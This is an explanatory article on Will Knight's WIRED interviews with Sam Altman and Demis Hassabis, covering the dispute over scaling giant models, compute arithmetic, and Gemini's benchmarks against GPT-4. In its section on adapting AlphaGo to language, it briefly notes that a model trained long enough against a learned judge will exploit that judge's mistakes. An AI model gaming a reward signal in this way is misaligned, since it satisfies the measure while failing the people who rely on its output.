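# Will Knight's interviews with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and other heads of AI labs

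## Who Will Knight is and how he reports what lab heads say

Will Knight is a senior writer at WIRED, an American technology magazine, where he covers artificial intelligence. Several of his articles since 2023 center on statements by lab heads, the chief executives or equivalent leaders of companies that build the most capable AI models. Two who appear repeatedly are Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. They made claims to Knight, or in his presence, about whether making models bigger would keep improving them, what their systems could do or would soon be able to do, and safety. Enough time has passed to check many of these claims.

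### Career and beat

Knight went from college to New Scientist, the British science weekly, and joined its technology team during an AI winter, a period when funding and interest dry up. He described those years in Carnegie Council's *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023), a podcast interview with Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the council. Knight remembered buying a university textbook on AI with only one small chapter on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a great many internal numbers. Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks. AI's successes at the time were more modest, such as statistical filters that learned to recognise spam, a job people had previously tried to do by hand.

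In 2008 he moved to MIT Technology Review, where he became senior editor for AI. The magazine's profile page, *Will Knight*, lists his articles up to October 2019, and Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reported that WIRED had hired him. At MIT Technology Review he covered fundamental advances in AI and China's AI boom, according to *Will Knight*, a short biography from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. He first travelled to China in 2015 to write about robotics, he says in Chineasy's *Will Knight*.

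One feature from that time, "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", opens with an experimental car that the chip maker Nvidia had put on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey. The car followed no instructions from an engineer or programmer. Afflictor's blog post *Will Knight* quotes his warning that machines which "operate in ways their creators don't understand" were something new in history. The titles of his shorter pieces could be blunter. One from August 2019 follows the news that Toyota was making its helper robots smarter with the verdict that "they'll still suck for a while".

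When Holland Michel asked him to define his beat, Knight said he tries to work on the most important questions about AI, which often come down to the power of particular companies, international relations and the rights of individuals. He divides his time between those questions and the technology itself. He said that understanding how the new systems worked was one of the most challenging parts of the job in 2023. Lab heads are natural people to talk to about both, since they run powerful companies and know what is happening inside their models.

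### The articles

The accounts of the WIRED articles given here rest on other people's reports of them and on Knight's own public remarks. The main pieces are these:

- 17 April 2023: Altman on giant models, which Knight (2023), in *OpenAI’s CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over*, reported from a public event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
- 26 June 2023: Hassabis on the coming Gemini, an article from an interview.
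- 6 December 2023: Hassabis on Gemini again, an article on the day of its launch.
- February 2024: Hassabis on scale, an edited question-and-answer interview.
- May 2025: Hassabis on the way to human-level AI, which Knight (2025), in *Google’s AI Boss Says Gemini’s New Abilities Point the Way to AGI*, reported from I/O, Google's annual event in Mountain View, California.

The format affects how well readers can tell what a lab head said and meant. Altman made the best-known remark of the set, that the era of giant AI models is over, while speaking to an audience over Zoom rather than in an interview, as Musto (2023) reported for Fox News in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*. An interviewer could have stopped him to ask what "giant" meant. In a news article, the reporter picks out a few sentences and connects them with paraphrase, which readers have to trust. An edited question-and-answer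 piece keeps more of the speaker's wording and shows what prompted it, though somebody has still cut it.

### Terms

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict text. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it increases with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. A company can therefore use far more compute to train a model without making it larger, so people who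 argue about "bigger" models do not always mean the same thing.

A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and training compute grow. It doesn't establish whether lower error also brings a particular ability, such as planning, and much of the disagreement about scale is over that question.

Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and reward instead of having it imitate examples. OpenAI used a version of it on ChatGPT in which people judged whether an answer seemed good. Knight told Holland Michel that this helped make the chatbot so popular. A multimodal model can work with images, sound or video as well as text.

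Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary by speaker. In his 2025 article, Knight called it a "fuzzy term" for machines with "human-like cleverness". Two lab heads who both expect AGI in five years may therefore be predicting different things, and one could later announce success by a standard the other would reject.

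### Hype and extrapolation

In the October 2023 interview, Knight explained that AI hype starts when people see a machine do one difficult thing well and mistakenly credit it with a general mind. He had watched this happen with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Knight interviewed Kasparov and talked to the engineers, whose machine used custom chips to look as many moves ahead as it could, along with some cleverer rules of thumb. He remembered the press coverage treating AI as a giant brain about to take over everything. He saw the same pattern with Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the game-playing programs from Hassabis's company, and most recently with ChatGPT.

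Knight said humans are "very hardwired" to see intelligence in other things, and he thought language set off this reflex more strongly than chess had. In conversation, people assume without proof that there is a mind behind the other speaker's words, and they extend that assumption to a program that talks fluently. ChatGPT was therefore likely to encourage the idea of a living intelligence more than Deep Blue did. Knight thought specialists were susceptible too, and said people within the field were "extrapolating massively" from recent progress to human and superhuman levels.

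The comparison is weaker for ChatGPT than for the older machines. Deep Blue's victory was almost no evidence of general ability, because it could only play chess, but a chatbot that can write a letter, explain a joke and produce working code provides some. Knight acknowledged this when he called the new models' abilities "general-seeming" and something to celebrate.

Knight had several reasons for doubting that progress would simply continue, some stronger than others. One started from the original aim of AI, which was to create human-like intelligence. Knight argued that the human mind is the only working model of such intelligence, and that cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience leave much of it unexplained. Language models predict the next word, and people do much that the models did not. But if nobody knows what human intelligence consists of, it is also unclear how far away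 it is. And next-word prediction is the task a model trains on, which does not by itself limit what the model has to learn to do that task well.

Knight also tested the models in his reporting and found them "weird and quirky" in ways that would be a problem for anything meant to be so generally useful. This was solid evidence about the models of 2023, but he could not tell from it which quirks were permanent.

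The sceptic then cited OpenAI's suggestion that scaling up alone might not yield much more performance. If so, he reasoned, the recent run of progress would not continue in the same way. He was relying on a lab head's statements, which support his argument a little less than he needed. Altman had told the MIT audience that OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways", so he was not forecasting a slowdown.

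Knight called this a hunch, said that "to some degree" he did not know, and conceded that the past year "blew everybody's socks off". Researchers had long thought that certain abilities were out of reach for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and some earlier AI winters began when the field found language too difficult. Then companies used more data and computing power, and some of those abilities emerged. Knight's concession weakens his case more than he acknowledged. When he said he would not bet on more of the same producing the missing pieces, he was relying on an intuition close to the one that had just failed, that deep learning would not lead to those abilities.

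### What a lab head's statement can show

Lab heads know things that reporters cannot look up. In his article on the MIT event, Knight could write only that OpenAI had "likely" trained GPT-4, its best model at the time, on trillions of words of text. Six months later he complained to Holland Michel about companies that advertise what may be the most powerful technology in history but will not let outsiders examine it. "That does not feel like science," he said. As long as companies keep this secrecy, a passing remark from Altman or Hassabis about where the next gains will come from may be the best evidence outsiders get. But lab heads are also raising money, recruiting researchers and selling products, and they choose which private facts to share.

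Readers can't simply discount for a lab head's commercial interest, because it doesn't always push in one direction. If a chief executive says that the returns from making models bigger are running out, this could be a confession, which people tend to believe because it goes against the speaker's interest. It could also help a company that has already built its giant model and would be happy to see rivals give up on theirs.

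Examining each claim in a statement helps more than guessing at the speaker's motives. In the 2025 article from I/O, Hassabis said that Gemini Pro outscored other models on LMArena, a public ranking that reflects which answers people prefer. Any reader could check that the same day and dispute only what the ranking measures. Hassabis also said that reaching AGI would mean honing abilities that Gemini already had in an early form, which nobody outside Google could check. That forecast deserves some weight because he is well informed, but less than it otherwise would because it presents his own product as the path to AGI.

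Headlines can further change what a lab head said. Knight quotes Altman as saying "I think we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models". In WIRED's headline, the "I think" is gone and the age of giant AI models is "already over". Knight's paraphrase, that further progress will not come from making models bigger, is also firmer than the quotation. The next day, Musto opened the Fox News story by attributing the claim that the age was already over to Altman himself. Researchers also encounter the remark through the headline, since *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on competition among AI developers, lists the article by that title in its bibliography.

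### How far AI news relies on industry

Journalists were building AI stories around executives well before ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. A University of Cambridge notice for a talk by Brennen lists the outlets as the Telegraph, Mail Online together with the Daily Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of WIRED.

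*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, a 2018 press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as relied on government sources and nearly twice as many as relied on academics. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. According to the release, journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

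The press release's word "dominated" fits the first of these figures better than the second. Industry prompted most of the stories but accounted for only a plurality of the sources. The researchers did not test whether stories from industry sources were less accurate than the rest. Their sample also differs greatly from an interview with Hassabis, since it is British coverage from 2018 and counts stories about running shoes and sex robots as "AI". But the same mechanism applies to such interviews. A company announces something, the announcement is the news, and the executive is the person available to explain it. Three of the five pieces listed above fit that description, since they concern a Google model that was about to appear, had just appeared or had just been upgraded.

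Brennen linked the pattern to cuts in specialist reporting, and Knight is the kind of specialist whose job those cuts remove. He also uses sources other than lab heads. MIT News quotes a WIRED article in which he reported on an MIT study that compared scaling laws with continuing improvements in efficiency and concluded that the very largest models may soon offer diminishing returns compared with smaller ones. The study addressed much the same question as Altman had in April 2023, but with a method that other researchers could check.

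## Altman's 2023 remark on giant models and the dispute over scale

Altman told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways", but he gave no figure for "giant" and did not name the other ways. People have since cited the remark as a prediction that parameter counts would stop growing, that their growth would slow, or that scaling would stop yielding worthwhile gains, and these predictions have not proved equally accurate.

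### The remark and its retellings

TechCrunch, a technology news site, covered the same event and reported more of Altman's remarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees 'end of an era' in number of parameters*, which drew on that coverage, he compared the race for parameters to the chip industry's race for gigahertz in the 1990s and 2000s. Chip makers used to advertise clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, as though it measured the chip's quality. Altman said clock speed is almost irrelevant in today's phone chips, which are much more powerful than the older processors. He also suggested that a future system might consist of several smaller models working together.

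Altman allowed at the same event that models might keep getting bigger. In the TechCrunch quotation that VentureBeat reprinted, he complained of "way too much focus on parameter count" but added that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure". He was objecting to size as a measure of models, and the chip analogy fits that objection better than it fits a forecast that growth is over. When clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, chip makers kept adding transistors and computers kept getting faster.

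In his article, Knight took the remark as a forecast and gave some support for it. Altman had said there were physical limits to how many data centers OpenAI could build and how fast. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 suggested diminishing returns from making models larger. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, a rival developer of language models, agreed that there were many ways to improve them without adding parameters. But a shortage of data centers limits how much computing a company can do, whereas Frosst was talking about model size.

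Several retellings went even further than WIRED's headline, which had already dropped Altman's "I think". AI Accelerator Institute wrongly wrote that Altman "spoke to Wired", and credited him with worries about environmental impact that appear in none of the quotations from the event. Kundu's TechSpot article, *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, said that models would keep improving despite "a marked reduction in the parameter count", which is close to the opposite of what Altman had conceded. In Fortune's newsletter, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported him as saying that ever-bigger language models were not the future. VentureBeat printed the concession but still announced that the era of unlimited data, computing and model size was ending. It attributed this mainly to cost, though it admitted that Altman had not cited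 cost directly. Futurism was more careful and pointed out that diminishing returns "are still returns".

VentureBeat also quoted Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, who interpreted the remark more narrowly. He thought it came from a technical observation that "we may have made models larger than necessary". DeepMind researchers had published strong evidence for this a year earlier.

### Parameters and training compute

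A common approximation for training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

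For a fixed C, a company can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They found that the two numbers should grow together, so that a company which doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. Most large models of the time had far too little training data for their size. The team then built Chinchilla to test the result against Gopher, an older and much larger DeepMind model. *EfficientLLM* (2025) gives the figures side by side:

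| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

By this approximation, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, though Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two budgets as the same. The gap is small compared with the fourfold difference in size. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

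The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives 20 training tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, and stresses that this minimizes error only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve millions of customers has reason to make its model smaller than the rule recommends and train it for longer, because a bigger model costs more every time somebody uses it.

Altman's remark was about parameters, but most of the argument that followed was about compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. The parameter count therefore understates the growth in compute, and it may not rise at all if the company also wants a cheap product.

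### The reported correction

In May 2023 Altman met privately in London with about 20 developers and startup heads. Raza Habib, who runs the startup Humanloop, described the meeting in a blog post, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. The page now contains only his introduction and a notice that OpenAI asked for the rest to be removed, but Fortune covered the post from an archived version in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023). It reported that, according to Habib, Altman said people had misinterpreted his remark about giant models, and that he had meant only that GPT-4 was already so large that OpenAI could not keep scaling up exponentially. He said future models would be two or three times bigger than GPT-4, not millions of times.

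A saved copy of *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* gives a different rate, with models that will "likely double or triple in size each year". Over three years, that would make them 8 to 27 times larger. Fortune's wording doesn't include "each year", so it describes a much smaller increase.

Either version would have been a slowdown. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 117 times as many. At the yearly rates in Habib's post, OpenAI would need four to seven years to repeat that jump. Habib also wrote that OpenAI's internal data showed the scaling laws still holding, and that larger models would continue to perform better.

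This is one participant's somewhat loose paraphrase, and neither Habib nor OpenAI immediately answered Fortune's request for comment. Habib wrote that OpenAI had made its models "millions of times bigger" in a few years, but *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research group Epoch AI (Erdil, 2024), gives parameter counts that make GPT-4 about 15,000 times the size of GPT-1. Altman may have been thinking of compute, or exaggerating. He also had a reason to reassure this audience, whose businesses depended on his models getting better. Still, the account is probably about right. It fits the concession Altman had already made in public at MIT, and OpenAI could have wanted an account of its private plans taken down whether or not it was accurate.

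Knight kept to the other interpretation, and was still relying on it when he spoke to Holland Michel four months after Fortune's story.

### Parameter counts after GPT-4

For about two years the leading models shrank, which is more than Altman had predicted. Erdil estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o had around 200 billion. OpenAI had published neither number, so he worked from prices and speeds. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user, which would be hard with a model of GPT-4's size. He warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even double that figure would be far below his estimate for GPT-4.

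Erdil's explanation was mostly economic. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had attracted so many users that the cost of running models became a large part of companies' spending. Companies responded by training smaller models on more text and by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large one. The phrase "end of the era" is a little odd given distillation, since a company needs a giant model before it can distil one. Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, and gave about an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

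Later estimates suggest that growth resumed. In April 2026 Bojie Li of the company Pine AI estimated model sizes by testing how many facts each model could recall, on the theory that facts take up space in a model that better training methods can't compress away. Li calibrated the test on 89 models of known size. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles figures on model sizes, lists Li's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. That is about five times Erdil's figure for GPT-4 three years earlier, or between 2 and 16 times if the interval is right. This range includes doubling every year and Fortune's "two or three times", but not tripling every year.

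Parameter counts have still grown, but far more slowly than they did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Of the three predictions, slower growth fits best, and Altman reportedly made that prediction to the developers in London.

### Training compute after GPT-4

By contrast, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, with a range of four to six times a year. This pace is compatible with what Habib reported. If a company splits a fivefold increase equally between parameters and data, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, each grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year, which is within "double or triple".

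The trend is an average over the models that used the most compute, and these were not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

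Part of the reason was the physical limit Altman had mentioned at MIT. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A hundredfold step up from GPT-4 would have tied up about half of them for three months, while customers were waiting to use them. A hundredfold step every two years requires a company to increase its capacity tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. A step every three years requires a little under fivefold growth each year.

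### Whether scaling stopped paying off

In late 2024 several news outlets reported that bigger training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most associated with the belief in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model trained in the old way, and many people found it underwhelming. You believes that OpenAI itself judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

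GPT-4.5 disappointed people who had hoped for more, but its gains may have matched the earlier scaling trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow plotted the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months, against their pretraining compute. He used the resulting line to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from about ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 landed on the line or slightly above it. The comparison assumes that a trend in Meta's models carries over to OpenAI's, which use different data and methods. If the trend does carry over, scaling was still producing the usual gains, and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 is not good evidence that it had stopped working.

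They may have hoped for more because of how scaling laws work. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* quotes Altman's 2025 statement that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement as the last, so going from $1 million to $10 million helps as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion. Returns per dollar therefore diminished even in the years when everybody agreed that scaling was working. So the diminishing returns in the GPT-4 report, which Knight's article cited, are weak evidence that an era was ending. The case for continuing to scale depends on whether the next tenfold increase is worth its price. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* similarly said that scaling was still working technically, while the improvement that an average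 user noticed was slowing.

By then OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models than scaling up pretraining. In September 2024 it released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining and write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving varies by task. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training stays at $2 million. Since reasoning models appeared, frontier scores on Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

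Reasoning models are the best candidate for Altman's "other ways". They came out 17 months after he spoke, and nothing he said at MIT shows that he had them in mind. The phrase is vague enough to fit almost any improvement, so he deserves only modest credit for the prediction.

### Altman's later statements

By early 2024, Altman was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars to make AI chips, which seems at odds with a belief in 2023 that more computing would soon stop helping. In *The Most Exciting Thing About Altman's Chip Dream*, Palazzolo and Gardizy took this as a sign that he thought a shortage of servers was the only obstacle to superintelligence. He could also have wanted the chips to serve customers, so the plan alone does not establish what he thought about training.

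Altman's remarks of February 2025 come closest to explaining his position. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning*, he called pretraining the "old world" and said that reasoning had given "models that are much smaller" the performance he would once have expected only from GPT-6. He also admitted that the new method "doesn't get better at everything". Pretraining on more text tends to improve a model broadly, whereas reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Altman therefore wanted to pretrain "a much bigger model" and add reasoning to it. This suggests he did not think giant models were finished, which agrees with what he reportedly said in London.

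By 2026 Altman sounded fully convinced of the value of scaling. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told a student hackathon in February that OpenAI had started from one idea, that "scaling deep learning seems to matter", and that its success had felt like discovering a law of physics. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him as saying at Stanford that year that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me". He acknowledged that the models still seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgment.

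Also in 2026, Altman said he would bet that somebody could find a new basic network design that improves on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the scaling approach, treated this as a surrender in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, contrasting it with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

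Marcus has a point that it is odd for Altman to recommend looking for a "mega breakthrough" after boasting that he already knew how to build AGI. But Altman can bet that a better design exists without admitting that the present one has stopped improving, or even that AGI requires the better one. The history of the transformer also counts against treating new architectures and scaling as alternatives, because the transformer was a new architecture whose great advantage was that companies could scale it up further than earlier ones.

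### Hassabis on scale

Hassabis has been more consistent on this question, and he distinguished earlier between the need for scale and the need for new ideas. Knight asked him about it in the edited interview of February 2024, shortly after Google had upgraded Gemini Pro to a version that the notice OODA Loop ran described as "more powerful for its size". Hassabis answered that reaching AGI would take as much scale as possible and also several new ideas, because abilities such as planning would not appear just from enlarging existing systems. That month he also told an industry conference that AGI was arriving gradually as compute, methods and data scaled, according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond* (2024).

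Marcus lists Hassabis among those who are "no longer on board" with pure scaling, but judging by the interview with Knight, Hassabis was not on board in 2024 either. He has not since moved toward the view that large language models are a dead end. He told Big Technology that if pushed he would guess that AGI needs "one or two more" big innovations, but that he was sure large foundation models (broadly trained models such as Gemini) would be a key component. He said the only debate was whether they would be the only component.

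His standard for AGI makes this position easier to hold. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Harry Stebbings, transcribed in *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he defined it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". A model that lacks even one of these fails the test, however good it is at everything else, so someone who applies this standard will naturally be slower to say that scale is sufficient. In the same interview he said that adding parameters still makes systems more intelligent, and that a lab also needs computing power to try out new ideas. A company short of chips would then fall behind on both scale and the innovations that Hassabis thinks AGI requires.

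## Hassabis's claim that Gemini would surpass ChatGPT

In June 2023 Hassabis told Knight that Google's next model, Gemini, would combine a large language model with methods from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

### The June 2023 interview

BGR's *Here's Why Google Thinks Its Gemini AI Will Surpass ChatGPT* reports that Gemini was still "a number of months" away and cites Knight's estimate that it would cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. Methods from AlphaGo were supposed to enable Gemini to plan and solve problems, which language models did badly at the time.

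The best-known claim from the interview is that Gemini would be more capable than the system behind ChatGPT. CMSWire's *Google DeepMind CEO Says Company's AI Will Surpass ChatGPT* attributes this to Hassabis without quoting him. The stronger word "eclipse" comes from WIRED's headline. Hassabis never mentions ChatGPT in the quotations reprinted by BGR and in Harrison Dupré's *Google AI Boss Says New System Will Be More Powerful Than OpenAI*. He said that "at a high level" Gemini would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. He didn't say which strengths, so this commits him to very little. Harrison Dupré wrote that Gemini might blow OpenAI's systems "out of the water".

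Hassabis also told Knight that "80 or 90 percent" of the innovations behind current AI came from Google or DeepMind. There is no agreed way to count innovations, but even if he was right, this is a poor reason to expect Google to make the better product. Google researchers had invented the transformer, but OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT. *Multimodal AI puts on quite a show* (Lazzaro, 2023) made the same point about Google that December.

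Google could have built a better model than OpenAI's without AlphaGo's techniques, so the claim about method has to be tested separately from the claim about capability. The word "eclipse" also suggests that people would leave ChatGPT for Gemini, but none of these reports attributes that prediction to Hassabis. It is also unclear which OpenAI model the claim about capability refers to. In June 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for subscribers, and OpenAI would keep improving its models while Google finished Gemini.

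### How AlphaGo works, and why language is harder

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search procedure:

1. The policy network looks at the board and gives each legal move a probability, so that the program can concentrate on a few promising ones.
2. The value network looks at a position and estimates the chance of winning from there.
3. Tree search looks ahead. The program follows a promising move, a likely reply, a reply to that, and so on until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It evaluates that position with the value network (and, in the 2016 version, also by playing a quick game to the end), then uses the result to update its opinion of every move along the way. After many thousands of repetitions it plays the move it has explored most.
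4. Self-play improves the networks. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human players, then had it play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. The value network learned from the results of such games.

BGR describes reinforcement learning as feedback after every decision, but AlphaGo's reward came only at the end of the game, as a win or a loss. Its value network made up for this by estimating the final result from positions in the middle of the game.

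A language model already resembles the policy network, since it assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The other parts are harder to adapt because they depend on the rules of Go, which determine exactly which position follows from a move and who has won. Those rules let a computer play and score millions of games without human help, but there is no such rule for deciding which of two letters of condolence is better. A developer can train another network to imitate human judgments and score the model's answers, but that network makes mistakes, and a model that trains against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. Looking ahead is also harder in conversation, because no rule determines what the other person will say.

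Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions because a computer can check many of the answers, so they were the obvious places to try AlphaGo's methods on language models.

### Gemini 1.0 against GPT-4

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use and Ultra for the hardest tasks. According to the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Ultra beat the previous best results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On MMLU it scored 90.04%, just above the 89.8% the test's designers estimated for human experts. The previous best, from GPT-4, was 86.4%.

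These two MMLU scores came from different methods. For Google's 90%, Ultra wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the answers agreed, that answer counted. Otherwise, the answer that Ultra gave without any written reasoning counted. GPT-4's 86.4% came from a single answer to each question, after five sample questions with their answers. With the same method for both models, the scores were:

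| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned answers, with the agreement rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five samples, then one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 by 2.7 points with the first method and trailed it by 2.7 with the second. Both methods are valid, but the second was closer to what people experienced with chatbots in 2023, because they normally got one answer to a question. The first method shows how much a model gains from extra computing while it answers, which was over six points for Ultra and less than one for GPT-4.

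Some of the other leads were tiny. On 150 questions from American mathematics competitions, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of three questions. Google's researchers also showed how easily such scores can change. After a hundred extra training steps on website extracts connected with HellaSwag, a common-sense test, Ultra's score on it rose to 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that the result depended on what was in the training data, and called for better tests. Ultra's advantage with images is more convincing. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, it scored 62.4%, more than five points above the previous best.

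Ultra was therefore about level with GPT-4 on text and better with images, a respectable result but not a decisive lead. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* reports that Google was withholding Ultra from the public until it finished safety testing, and had put Pro into its chatbot, Bard. According to Google's announcement, Pro beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks, though not all. Nearly nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the version of Gemini that people could try was about as good as ChatGPT's free version. Google released Ultra on 8 February 2024.

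Google's demonstration video made the gap look smaller than it was. Google had given Gemini still frames and written prompts, then edited the results into a spoken conversation in which the model appeared to watch someone's hands and chat about them in real time. Disclaimers elsewhere explained some of this, but the video did not make it clear. Gemini could do impressive things with still pictures. At a press briefing, it found the step at which a student's handwritten mathematics had gone wrong. But the video made the model look faster and easier to use than it would be for users. A week after the launch, Lazzaro concluded that multimodal AI was "still in its infancy".

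### What Hassabis said at the launch

Knight interviewed Hassabis again for the launch, and Hassabis described Gemini as a new kind of AI because it was multimodal. He compared this to the way people learn about the world through their senses as well as language, and said that Google DeepMind was looking at how to combine Gemini with robots.

Google's *Introducing Gemini* calls the model "natively multimodal", meaning that the company pretrained it on several kinds of data from the start. The software turns text, pictures, sound and video frames into a single sequence, which one network processes. Developers had often trained separate networks for text and images and connected them afterwards. GPT-4 could already handle images, so the novelty was in how Google trained Gemini. Google was already promoting Gemini as multimodal before the AlphaGo idea ran late. CMSWire quotes Sundar Pichai,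 Google's chief executive, praising its "impressive multimodal capabilities" in May 2023, a month before Hassabis spoke to Knight.

Still, the emphasis had moved away from planning, which six months earlier had been one of the main reasons to expect something special from Gemini. In an interview with Platformer that week, Casey Newton asked whether Gemini might be good at planning. Hassabis answered that his team was "pushing hard on that", and later named planning among the abilities that current systems lacked. Pichai called these abilities "innovations to come".

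Hassabis told Newton that multimodality was a prerequisite, since an agent has to understand its surroundings before it can act in them. This makes sense for a robot or a program that operates a web browser. But AlphaGo planned very well without sensory input, and the argument doesn't explain why planning had to wait in mathematics or programming, where the model can get everything it needs as text.

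The technical report, *Gemini*, contains little that came from AlphaGo either. It describes a transformer that Google trained on a much larger scale than its predecessor, PaLM 2. Google chose the amount of data for the largest models by the approach that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, then applied reinforcement learning based on human judgments, as OpenAI had done for ChatGPT. By December 2023, Google had also combined a language model with search, but in AlphaCode 2, a separate system built on Gemini, rather than in the Gemini it was selling. AlphaCode 2 writes a great many candidate programs and discards those that fail tests. It placed within the top 15% of entrants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where the first AlphaCode had only reached the top half.

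### Search and reinforcement learning after Gemini 1.0

Hassabis was still discussing the idea in early 2024. Metacast's *Demis Hassabis* lists putting AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, "atop LLMs" among the topics of a podcast interview from that time.

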